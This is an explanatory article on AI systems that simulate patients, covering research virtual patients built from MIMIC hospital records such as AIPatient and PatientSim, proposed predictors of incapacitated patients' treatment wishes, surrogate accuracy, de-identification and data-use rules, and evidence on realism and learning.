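# Simulating real patients and doctors with AI for medical training and treatment decisions: the cases and the ethical concerns

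## What it means to simulate a real patient

People already stand in for patients in medicine. Medical schools hire trained actors, called standardized patients, so that students can practise, and hospitals ask relatives to speak for patients who cannot speak for themselves. Researchers and companies are now building software for both roles. Most of it runs on large language models, AI systems that are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it and can hold a conversation in character. Some of these programs play a patient whose identity doesn't matter, while others answer as, or on behalf of, a particular person.

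Two imagined scenes show how different those jobs are. In the first, a medical student has twenty minutes to work out why a man in his sixties came to the emergency department with chest pain. She types questions and a chatbot answers as the man, telling her when the pain started, which tablets he takes and how much he drinks. The man was real, and the developers took his symptoms and test results from a hospital record, removed his name and let the model make up his wording. If the chatbot gets something wrong, the student's teacher can check the record and correct the mistake.

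In the other scene, a woman has been unconscious in intensive care for two weeks after a stroke, and her doctors need to know whether to keep her on the ventilator. She left no written instructions, and her children disagree. One of them asks a program trained on her emails and medical notes, which predicts that she would probably refuse. No teacher knows the correct answer here, and a mistake could end her life or prolong it against her will. Chatbots like the student's already exist, but programs like the family's are mostly proposals and early prototypes.

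These systems differ in whether they represent one identified person or a case that developers derived from a record, and in whether people use them to teach or to make decisions. The student's chatbot is a virtual patient, software that plays a patient for learners, and it represents a case. The family's program is a patient model, an AI model that answers as or for one identified patient, and it informs a decision. Chatbots that would answer on behalf of body donors, people who left their bodies for anatomy teaching, would represent identified people but be used to teach. Simulated future selves let living patients consult a model of who they may become before they choose a treatment, and doctor copies use the same technique to simulate doctors. Systems that represent a derived case are rarely used for treatment decisions, because those decisions concern a particular patient.

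### Twins of the body and twins of the mind

The word "twin" turns up often in this field, and it covers two very different things. Engineers had it first. As Bruynseels, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Digital Twins in Health Care*, explain, a design drawing of a jet engine applies to every engine that a factory builds from it, while a digital twin tracks one engine. Sensors keep feeding the model that engine's actual state, so engineers can spot a failing part before it breaks or try out a repair on the computer. A medical digital twin does the same for a particular person's body or organ. Bruynseels and colleagues illustrate the attraction with blood pressure: a cuff yields a handful of readings over a lifetime, whereas a wearable device could establish what is normal for this patient at night, under stress or after coffee. (They call such models "virtual patients" too, which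 has nothing to do with chatbots for students.)

A digital psychological twin is a model of a particular person's values, preferences and way of speaking. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the kind of AI that the family in intensive care would consult.

A very good digital twin of a patient's body would still not tell the family what the patient would want. Comerci, Mosetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can digital brain twins dissolve the uncertainties surrounding unresponsive wakefulness?* that this holds even for a twin of the brain. They consider unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, also known as the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes and have sleep–wake cycles but show no sign of awareness. A brain twin could in principle help a great deal with medical questions. Doctors often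 mistake the condition for others (one study they cite found errors in 43% of 40 patients), and researchers could test drugs on the twin without risk to anyone. But the twin copies the brain's physical features and functions, so "no personal preferences or directives can be extrapolated from the replica".

In one example, a woman's religion regards the withdrawal of artificial nutrition as killing, and her husband intends to honour that belief and keep her alive. Then a brain twin predicts that she will never recover and that she is, and will remain, in constant pain. The prediction gives him more information but makes his choice harder, because no reading from her brain can show how she would have weighed her faith against her suffering.

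### Deciding for someone who cannot

Doctors ordinarily ask patients which treatment they want. But many of the sickest patients have lost decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a treatment choice. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the trade publisher Relias Media that, by some estimates, somebody other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. This is usually a human surrogate, a relative, friend or appointed person who decides for an incapacitated patient. Most US states have a standard order for choosing a relative as surrogate when the patient has named nobody.

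Under the standard of substituted judgment, surrogates should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, with capacity, and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches. Software can help only with the factual question. Even if the husband in the example learned for certain that his wife would have accepted the pain, he would still need a reason to abide by her choice. The usual reason is respect for the autonomy she once had.

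When nobody knows the patient's wishes, surrogates use the best interests standard and choose whatever does the patient the most good. This standard can be hard to apply. Comerci and colleagues imagine a five-year-old with a brain injury who has a 40% chance of recovery and would almost certainly have a severe cognitive disability if he recovered. He has no earlier views to reconstruct, and people disagree about which of his interests should count most. Earp and colleagues add that if one treatment were plainly best, doctors could just give it. The hard cases require weighing length of life against quality of life.

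In practice, surrogates mix the two standards. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a national survey in which US physicians largely agreed that the patient's wishes should come first. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, gave more thought to the patient's well-being than to the patient's wishes.

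An advance directive, written while a person still has capacity, should settle what treatment they would want after losing it, but few people have one. *Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive* (2017) pooled 150 studies of 795,909 people and found that 36.7% had a directive, including those who had only named a decision-maker. Only 29.3% had a living will, the part that covers treatment. Chronically ill people were only slightly more likely to have a directive than healthy adults (38.2% against 32.7%). The American figure was still about a third in *Advance directives prior to COVID-19 diagnosis* (2025), and *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* (2026) found a figure of 11.1% among older Koreans. Existing directives are often out of date or too vague to apply.

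A deeper problem than missing paperwork is that some older patients may have no settled preference for a relative, or a model, to infer. In the survey behind *Older patients and intensive care* (2026), 35.7% of older patients had never thought about life-sustaining measures, and 73.1% would rather hand the decision to someone else.

### How well human surrogates do

Any tool that predicts patients' wishes has to be compared with the relatives it would advise, and nearly everyone takes the relatives' accuracy from one systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006). The review pooled 16 studies, with 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In each study, researchers described a situation to the patient, such as a coma after a major stroke with recovery unlikely, and asked whether the patient would want doctors to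 restart a stopped heart. The surrogate independently guessed the patient's answer, and the guesses were right in 68% of 19,526 comparisons. Surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand.

That last finding surprises people, and the evidence on it is not unanimous. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion went with markedly better guesses. More recent work, which *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reviews, mostly sides with the pessimists: talking makes surrogates less likely to admit they don't know, without making them much more accurate. (Whether better planning conversations would still beat any software is a separate dispute.)

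The 68% comes from guesses about imagined situations, since nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suspect that real surrogates do worse, because they must take in complicated medical facts while they are frightened and grieving. The figure also averages easy and hard questions. The same surrogates reached 78% in a subset of scenarios that dealt mostly with familiar matters such as coma and resuscitation. Across the dementia studies in the 2024 review, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

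Then there is the question of what a percentage like this is worth. Raw accuracy, the share of a person's choices that a predictor gets right, looks impressive whenever most people want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) has a neat example. Asked to choose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 195 of 200 patients took the drug. Their surrogates predicted 192 of the 200 choices correctly, or 96%. A stranger who said "yes" every time would have scored 97.5%. Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

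κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Raw agreement was 0.960, so κ is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across all four stroke scenarios, raw agreement averaged 76.5%, and kappa never exceeded 0.18. When a model matches or beats relatives on raw accuracy, that result should also be corrected for chance agreement.

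Why do people who love the patient guess so badly? One answer is projection: they assume the patient thinks as they do. In October 2026 Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published the largest recent test in *JAMA Network Open*. They gave nearly 6,000 US adults two stories each about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness, one patient with dementia and one without, and varied details such as the advance directive at random. Overall, respondents favoured life-sustaining treatment for 21.5% of the patients with dementia and 39.8% of the others, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). Pieters (2026), in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, breaks the figures down by directive:

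| What the patient had requested in an advance directive | Treatment recommended, patient with dementia | Treatment recommended, patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| No directive | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Comfort-focused care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

The top row proves little, since many people would refuse a ventilator for themselves if they had dementia. The middle row is more troubling because these patients had asked for treatment in writing, yet respondents recommended it for only 41% of those with dementia. People who wanted such treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it for the patient. An earlier paper on the same question, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024), found that respondents relied on their own preferences when the patient's were unclear,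 which is when a family would use a predictor. But the respondents were members of the public reading short stories that didn't give the patient's chance of survival or the severity of the dementia, so they knew and felt less than someone at a real bedside would.

In *Systematic Review*, Wendler and Rid (2011) examined 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates and concluded that making treatment decisions for patients places an emotional burden on at least a third of surrogates. In intensive care, surrogates run a high risk of lasting anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (2023) attributes part of that risk to making the decisions. Surrogates may feel responsible for a death if they withdraw treatment, or for the patient's suffering if they continue it.

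The argument for prediction software is based on both inaccuracy and distress. Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid proposed a Patient Preference Predictor that would use survey data on similar people. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version that would learn from the patient's own data.

### How a model comes to play a person

Developers have three main ways to make a language model play somebody, and they often combine them. The simplest is to write instructions that describe the person, their history and their manner, perhaps with a few sample answers to imitate. This doesn't change the model itself. The second is to keep the person's record outside the model and add a search step. When a student asks about medication, the program finds the relevant lines of the record and adds them to the question, so a teacher can later trace the answer to its source. The third is fine-tuning,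 in which the developer continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as one person's emails or transcripts of their talks with doctors. This shifts the numerical settings inside the model towards that person's habits. Earp and colleagues favour fine-tuning for predicting a patient's wishes, but nobody can trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular email. With all three methods, when the material on the person runs out, the model usually fills the gap with whatever is plausible for people in general.

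A simulated patient must first of all be accurate. The student's chatbot is accurate if it matches the record, and the family's program is accurate if it matches the choice the mother would have made. Researchers can test the second kind of accuracy only indirectly, by asking people who still have the capacity to decide what they would choose.

A simulation can predict a person's decision accurately and still misrepresent them. A program might correctly predict that a woman would refuse the ventilator, then explain the refusal in the first person, in something like her own style, with reasons she never held. This risk is smaller for the man on whom the student's chatbot is based, because nobody in the room knows who he was.

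Simulations may mislead the people who rely on them. A student may bring habits learned from a chatbot to the ward, and a family may mistake an estimate of their mother's wishes for her own words. Earp and colleagues hope that surrogates will take comfort from a prediction based on information about their own relative. They may well be right, but a wrong prediction would comfort them just as much.

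## AIPatient and PatientSim: practice patients built from hospital records

The chatbot that the student questioned in the chest-pain case took its symptoms from a real man's file. Two research systems, AIPatient and PatientSim, work this way, using records from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of databases about patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Hospital staff wrote the notes and logged the drugs and test results during routine care. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then removed names and other identifying details. Other scientists can apply for the data through PhysioNet, a website that distributes medical research data.

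Few hospitals let outsiders read doctors' notes. In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe MIMIC as the only public dataset that combines clinical notes with the information nurses collect when a patient arrives at the emergency department. Developers who want realistic cases therefore keep using MIMIC, whose records come from one Boston hospital.

### One question's route through AIPatient

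A team with members at the University of Michigan, Stanford University and Mass General Brigham built AIPatient from MIMIC-III, a version of the database that covers intensive-care patients. To make the notes searchable by a program, a language model picked out symptoms, allergies, past illnesses and similar facts, and the team stored them in a knowledge graph, a database of facts with labelled links between them. One link might join a patient to "shortness of breath", and another might join that symptom to "three days". The graph covers 1,495 patients.

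The team measured how faithfully the graph reproduces the records with an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. Precision, *P*, is the share of extracted facts that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the facts in the notes that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

AIPatient's graph had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision, the share of extracted facts that are correct, and recall, the share of facts in the notes that the model extracted. If a note mentions ten symptoms and the model lists nine, eight of them correctly, precision is 8/9, recall is 8/10 and F1 is about 0.84. If AIPatient's precision and recall were equal, about one in nine extracted facts would be wrong, and the model would have missed about one in nine of the facts in the notes.

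Suppose a student is interviewing a man from this graph whose notes mention three days of shortness of breath. She types, "How long have you had trouble breathing?" Six agents, each a language model with its own instructions, share the work of answering:

1. The retrieval agent works out which part of the graph should hold the answer, in this case the man's symptoms and how long they lasted.
2. The abstraction agent restates the question in more general terms, because the graph may list the symptom as "dyspnea" and have no entry for "trouble breathing".
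3. The query agent writes the lookup in the database's own language, and the database returns "three days".
4. The checker agent compares this result with the question and orders another search if they don't match.
5. The rewrite agent turns the bare fact into something a patient might say, in keeping with a personality that the team assigned.
6. The summarization agent updates a running summary of the conversation, so that the system can follow if the student next asks whether "it" gets worse at night.

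This is the most elaborate form of the search method, so a teacher can trace an answer to the graph and then to the note. But the rewriting model still produces the wording, and it could easily add a detail the man may never have mentioned, such as the stairs being the worst part.

In the team's own tests, the six agents together answered 94.15% of questions about the records correctly, more than versions of the system with some or all of the agents missing. The answers were at about an American fifth- or sixth-grade reading level. Accuracy didn't change detectably when the team reworded the questions or gave the patient a different personality (p > 0.1 in both tests), though this doesn't prove that these changes have no effect. The 94% and the 0.89 describe different steps, and errors can accumulate across them. If the extraction step put a wrong symptom into the graph, even a perfect lookup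 will return it.

Fan and Yu released the graph to other researchers through PhysioNet as *AIPatient KG* (2025), together with data from CORAL, a set of cancer notes. Members of the team have since used simulated patients to test AI doctors. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), Niu, Yu and colleagues had language models interview simulated patients from a main cohort of 437 people and scored the models on eight kinds of clinical competence. A mistake in a simulated patient can therefore distort a model's score as well as confuse a student. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) points out that the simulator is part of the measuring instrument, since its replies determine what evidence the interviewer can collect.

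### PatientSim: a real illness with an invented temperament

AIPatient is designed mainly to get the facts right. PatientSim is also meant to simulate patients who are difficult in the ways that real ones are, because a frightened or suspicious patient can lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

Kyung and colleagues started from 425,087 visits to the Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019. They kept visits with a single diagnosis and chose five common illnesses: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, bowel obstruction and stroke. They dropped patients whose notes mentioned coma, altered mental status or slurred speech. After further filtering and sampling, they had 170 profiles, each with 24 items.

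Some of these items came straight from the hospital's tables. For others, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model extracted symptoms, medical history and habits from the doctor's summary of the stay. Doctors often don't record whether a patient exercises or what they do for a living, and the de-identification software leaves blanks in the text. Kyung and colleagues had the model fill these gaps with "realistic, plausible responses", giving it the patient's age, gender, race, marital status, insurance and medical history.

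The persona has no connection to the record at all. It has four axes:

- personality, with six settings (neutral, impatient, distrustful, overanxious, overly positive and verbose);
- command of English, with three levels;
- recall of medical history, either high or low;
- confusion, either normal or high.

The first three axes give 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. Highly confused patients come in only one version, with a neutral personality, intermediate English and good recall, for a total of 37. The developers assigned these combinations to the profiles at random.

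| Part of a PatientSim patient | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Age, marital status, insurance | Hospital tables |
| Gender, race, main complaint, pain score, medication, diagnosis | Emergency department tables |
| Symptoms, past illnesses, allergies, family history | Doctor's summary, condensed by a model |
| Job, household, children, exercise, smoking, alcohol, drugs | Doctor's summary where recorded, otherwise invented by a model |
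| Personality, command of English, memory, confusion | Designers' settings, assigned at random |
| Wording, and answers to questions the profile doesn't cover | The model playing the patient |

When a question goes beyond the patient's profile, PatientSim's model improvises an answer that fits the profile. Earlier simulators often replied "I don't know" to unexpected questions or treated missing test results as normal. The developers eventually chose Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. In test conversations based on 52 profiles, it produced 2,087 sentences containing information, of which 817 (39%) included at least one detail that wasn't in the profile. Among the sentences that touched on something in the profile, 98% were consistent with it.

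Clinicians rated the improvised details 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility, which is reassuring for a teacher who wants a coherent case. But a plausible detail would suit many similar patients, so the score doesn't show whether the details were true of the actual patient. *VeriSim* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, objects that a model told to act forgetful may invent a timeline that contradicts the record. PatientSim's 98% accuracy score doesn't address this problem, because Kyung and colleagues tested accuracy only on neutral, clear-headed patients with good memories.

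Four clinicians held 108 conversations with PatientSim and gave it an average of 3.89 out of 4 for how well it played its persona, how realistic it seemed and how useful it would be for teaching, though these ratings are not an independent comparison with human speech. The clinicians named the right illness among their top three guesses for 83% of neutral patients and 88% of overanxious ones, but for only 69% of the overly positive patients, who play their symptoms down. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense and is the best argument for adding personas, because students also need practice with patients who are harder to diagnose.

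PatientSim is less realistic in one respect, because the model is told the final diagnosis and instructed not to reveal it, while a real patient in the emergency department doesn't know what is wrong. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), which borrowed the system, found that its patients often describe their symptoms in enough detail to diagnose. Knowing the diagnosis may be one reason. When the model was instructed to be vaguer about where a symptom was, how it felt and when it began, clinicians judged the result more realistic than the original.

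### What a record leaves out

A hospital record mostly contains what clinicians noticed, thought relevant and had time to write down, so a patient built from one is not necessarily a good likeness of the real person. PatientSim takes its symptoms from a summary that doctors write at the end of the stay, when they know the diagnosis. They naturally keep the details that turned out to matter and tidy the order of events. A man with chest pain may have spent ten minutes talking about his sister's heart attack before he mentioned the pain in his own arm. A simulated patient based on the summary will give the doctors' tidied version in the first person.

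Records also contain mistakes and readings that reflect only one moment. When Kyung and colleagues examined the replies that contradicted a profile, the pain score was the most common cause. Nearly half of the 170 patients had a recorded pain level of zero, in some cases because the pain that brought them in had eased by the time a nurse asked. Other profiles contradicted themselves. One patient was listed as widowed in one field and described as caring for a spouse in another. A model that follows such a profile closely will repeat its errors.

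*VeriSim* goes further and argues that MIMIC is the wrong source. Its intensive-care patients are often sedated or on a ventilator, so a natural conversation based on their records couldn't have happened. This criticism is largely mistaken about PatientSim, which uses records of emergency visits. Of its patients, 56% walked in, and Kyung and colleagues had removed the records that mentioned coma or trouble speaking. The criticism is stronger against AIPatient, whose patients all passed through intensive care. Even there, many patients could talk when they arrived or had relatives who told the doctors what had happened, and clinicians recorded these accounts in their own words.

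The largest omission is the patient's feelings. This matters little when a student is practising how to ask about medication, but a great deal when she is practising how to tell someone that treatment has stopped working. *EmoPatient* (2026) simulates patients for such conversations from MIMIC records of people with metastatic cancer. It uses 20 of 354 suitable cases and gives each one three personalities. A separate component, the Emotion Director, steers the patient's feelings from one reply to the next. This is probably a sensible way to build a teaching tool, but the fear it adds to a real person's medical record is a designer's idea of how such a person would feel.

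### Consent, and the risk of recognition

The researchers did not ask patients for consent to include their records in MIMIC. The ethics boards of the hospital and MIT approved the database and waived this requirement because the project didn't affect anyone's care and the researchers had removed identifying details. Such waivers are normal for research on old records, and contacting tens of thousands of former patients would have been nearly impossible.

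US law permits it too. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers only health information that can identify a person, so a hospital may share de-identified data without permission. To de-identify data, the hospital can have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or it can use the Safe Harbor method. Under Safe Harbor, it must delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, street addresses and exact dates, and have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Kyung and colleagues note that the emergency and clinical-note databases they used follow Safe Harbor.

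The law's question is whether anyone could recognise the patient. A patient might object on other grounds. Agreeing to be one row in a study of pneumonia is different from agreeing to become a character who speaks as "I", answers a stranger's questions about drugs and sex, and has a short temper that somebody assigned at random. Against this, doctors have taught from anonymous cases for generations, and medicine would be worse without them. As long as nobody can connect the character with the person, it is hard to say what harm the person suffers. (Body donors are a harder case, since their chatbots would keep their identities.)

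The invented details weaken this defence a little. Suppose the doctor wrote nothing about alcohol, and the model makes the patient a heavy drinker because of his race and because he has Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. This may never harm the man himself, but the student learns a stereotype from what she takes to be a real case. Plausibility ratings won't catch this, because a stereotype can seem plausible. Kyung and colleagues say that these habits rarely affect critical outcomes, but smoking is a major risk factor for heart attack and stroke, two of their five illnesses.

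De-identification can also fail. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names by matching birth date, sex and postal code against a list of voters. Safe Harbor removes the exact birth date and full postal code, but it leaves the patient's sex and most of the medical story, which is sometimes rare. An elderly woman with an unusual genetic disease who came in after a fall at her grandson's wedding may be easy to recognise for anyone who was there. Safe Harbor's list also covers any other unique identifying characteristic, but software that searches for names and numbers is poorly suited to judging which stories are unique. Anyone who did recognise her in a practice patient would have no way to tell whether its drinking history was hers or made up by a model.

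Outsiders can't easily measure this risk. Researchers who sign PhysioNet's data use agreement promise not to try to identify anyone and to report anything they find that might allow it. This protects patients, but it also means a team can't simply test its own simulator by trying to identify the patients whose records it uses.

Another worry is that language models sometimes repeat their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages of its training text word for word, including people's contact details. Eric Lehman and colleagues found less leakage from hospital notes. They trained BERT, an older Google model, on MIMIC-III notes with made-up names inserted, and simple probing recovered almost nothing useful. They warned that stronger attacks might succeed, and today's models are far larger.

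Memorised text is a danger mainly for systems that fine-tune a model on records. AIPatient and PatientSim instead give the model the facts it needs during the conversation, so a student can get them without any attack, just by asking, and the system should answer.

### PhysioNet's rules on commercial models

The best models usually run on someone else's computers, so giving them facts from the records during a conversation can conflict with PhysioNet's agreement, which forbids researchers to share the data with anyone else. In April 2023, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* clarified that this ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface. It suggested Microsoft's Azure version of the same models, provided that researchers opted out of human review. Kyung and colleagues followed this advice. They used OpenAI's model through Azure and Gemini through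 Google's cloud service, and ran Llama on their own machines.

PhysioNet's current notice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), is stricter. It no longer suggests any company's service and strongly recommends models that researchers run locally. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure that it keeps none of the data, doesn't train on them and lets no employee read them. PhysioNet adds that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, since a service can still log or cache text internally, and that researchers who can't verify a service's practices shouldn't use it. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) contained no newer rule on language models as of 21 November.

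The notice is confusing because it repeats the ban on sending data to third parties through their interfaces, then explains how to do so carefully. Presumably PhysioNet regards a service that neither stores the data nor shows it to anyone as closer to a rented computer than to a third party. For practice patients, running a model locally has become easier to recommend. In PatientSim's tests, an open model on four graphics cards did better overall than the commercial ones, and open models have improved considerably since.

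Even with a local model, using these simulated patients in a classroom raises a problem of data access. Researchers should treat anything they derive from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only on the original terms, according to PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024). Fan and Yu's graph is on PhysioNet under such terms. But people who sign the agreement state that they want the data solely for scientific research, and it doesn't mention teaching. All four clinicians who tested PatientSim held PhysioNet credentials. A class of 150 medical students would not, yet each of them could ask a simulated patient for most of the information in his profile.

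Read strictly, PhysioNet's terms would require a school to get credentials for every student and to argue that its course counts as research. PhysioNet warned in June 2026 that staff changes were likely to delay credential applications significantly. A school that used its own hospital's records would avoid these terms, but it would have to de-identify the records itself, and the patients might live nearby.

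PatientSim's profiles are real patient data with the names removed, and PhysioNet treats them as such. PatientSim's developers nonetheless describe the system as a privacy-preserving way to test AI doctors "without real patient data". No living patient takes part in the conversations, which is an advantage.

### The case for patients who never existed

Developers can avoid the restrictions on hospital records by inventing patients. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives privacy rules and the scarcity of records as reasons for doing so. Its 3,000 simulated patients come from medical licensing questions, online question banks, published case reports and cases written by a model. They cover 21 specialties, compared with PatientSim's five illnesses. The developers split each case into small units of information and let the patient release at most three at a time. Then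 they add vagueness, faulty memory and emotion. Users don't need credentials to talk to these patients because the cases don't come from hospital files.

The published cases also describe real people, although medical journals generally require consent before they print anything that could identify a patient. A model that writes new cases draws on its training data, so the whole patient may be as stereotyped as the guesses PatientSim makes about drinking and a few other missing fields.

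The bigger problem with exam questions is that they are written to have an answer, so they include the details needed to reach it. When Gong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full profiles, it diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly, compared with 40% from the main complaint alone. Real emergency visits are messier. They may involve a second illness that obscures the first, a drug that nobody can explain, or no firm diagnosis, and someone writing a case would not think to include much of this.

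PatientSim gives up part of this advantage as well. Its developers kept only visits with one diagnosis code, limited the length of the medical history and discarded profiles that didn't fit the diagnosis well enough. These choices made the cases clear enough to score, but also more like exam questions. The main advantage the profiles keep is that they can be checked against a real record. If a student insists that a heart attack can't begin with an upset stomach, her teacher can point to the record of a patient whose heart attack did.

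## How lifelike virtual patients are and what students learn from them

A teacher can check a virtual patient's symptoms against the hospital record, but the record can't show whether it talks like a real patient. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas tried to measure this in two papers, from 2025 and November 2026. Both use a collection of practice interviews in which senior Canadian medical students played the doctor and resident doctors, who are still training as specialists, played the patient.

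### Comparing AI patients with acted ones

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2025) summarised each of 44 student interviews about breathing problems as a script of symptoms, habits and medical history. They gave the scripts to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and asked it the students' questions in their original order. Two clinical educators then checked 1,094 exchanges. On average, they rated 96.6% accurate and appropriate. The most common fault was a false or invented detail (2.8%).

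The educators only marked errors, so the paper doesn't show whether experts can tell an AI patient from a human one. Fifty psychology undergraduates tried to tell them apart, each reading 20 excerpts, half of them from GPT-4o. They recognised 81.2% of the human excerpts but only 42% of the AI ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. From this result, the researchers conclude that the virtual patients often passed as human.

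That conclusion is too generous, because the undergraduates called about 70% of all the excerpts human, which raised their accuracy on the human excerpts and lowered it on the computer-generated ones. Across both kinds, they were right about 62% of the time, which is better than guessing. The half who had received a short hint that computers rarely say "um" or repeat themselves scored 68%, against 55% for the others.

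The residents used more words than GPT-4o but fewer distinct words, and they said "oh" and "hmm" more often. GPT-4o also tended to give long answers where the human had been brief, and vice versa.

For the second paper, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, put 21 of the interviews to ten models and scored the replies on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Measure | Resident doctors | The ten models |
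|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Similarity to the resident's reply | The yardstick | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest |
| Grounding | Similarity of the reply to the doctor's question | 0.841 | 0.874 to 0.902 |
| Language | Words per reply | 12.9 | 11.8 for GPT-4o, 89.7 for Mixtral 8x7B |
| Language | Interjections per reply | 1.12 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Emotion | Share of neutral replies | 69.3% | About 51% on average |

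No model came closest on every dimension. All ten kept nearer to the doctor's question than the residents did, and all used fewer interjections.

The similarity scores need some care. A separate program turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares two lists *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

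Identical lists score 1. In the first paper, GPT-4o's replies averaged 0.871 when compared with the residents' replies, but much of that score probably comes from both texts being about coughs. In the second paper, the same scoring program gave 0.841 to the residents' replies and the questions they were answering, even though a question doesn't mean the same thing as its answer.

### What an acted yardstick can show

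The first paper's abstract says the undergraduates struggled to tell the virtual patients from "real patients". These "real patients" were doctors pretending to be ill. Researchers use acted interviews because privacy rules make conversations with real patients hard to obtain. The second paper calls the acted interviews an imperfect gold standard.

A resident who plays a patient knows which symptoms matter, isn't frightened and has no illness to remember. A model that matches the resident therefore talks like a doctor playing a patient. That is useful to a school that wants a cheaper substitute for role-play, but it is weak evidence that the model talks like the patients students will meet on the wards.

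The models expressed more fear than the residents (by 6.9 percentage points) and more sadness (by 5.3), according to the emotion scores. The models may have exaggerated these emotions, or they may have been closer than the residents to a real patient who can't breathe and thinks she is dying. A comparison with acted interviews can't show which is true.

In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), six clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. One found them slightly realistic, four moderately realistic and one very realistic. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) describes an "empathy gap" that earlier evaluations have repeatedly reported, in which medical learners find the dialogue fluent but don't feel they are talking with a person.

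### Accuracy and learning in the reviews

The wider literature offers more evidence, but that evidence is not much stronger. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lebai Lutfi, 2026) reviewed 39 studies. Reported rates of invented or irrelevant content ranged from 0.31% to 5%. Reported accuracy varied widely, from 45% to 98%, partly because the studies measured different things. A typical evaluation involved 10 to 50 students and 3 to 10 experts.

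Few of the systems simulated a patient with several diseases at once. This is a serious gap because many older patients have several conditions, and students who practise only on one disease at a time don't learn to ask which condition is causing a symptom such as breathlessness.

The evidence on learning is even thinner. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients*, reviewed 28 studies, all of them favourable. Of 23 evaluations, only five measured learning objectively and three used validated tools. Most asked users for their opinions of the experience. A later review, *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education* (2026), is more encouraging because 11 of its 15 studies examined some learning outcome. In psychiatry, *Effectiveness of AI-enhanced virtual patients for psychiatric interview training*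 (2026) pooled studies and found gains in interview performance, knowledge and confidence.

In *A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a random number table to assign 25 students to practise with an AI system and 25 to continue with ordinary role-play. They report better history-taking and greater satisfaction in the AI group. But the system also assessed students, so the benefit may not have come from the simulated patient alone.

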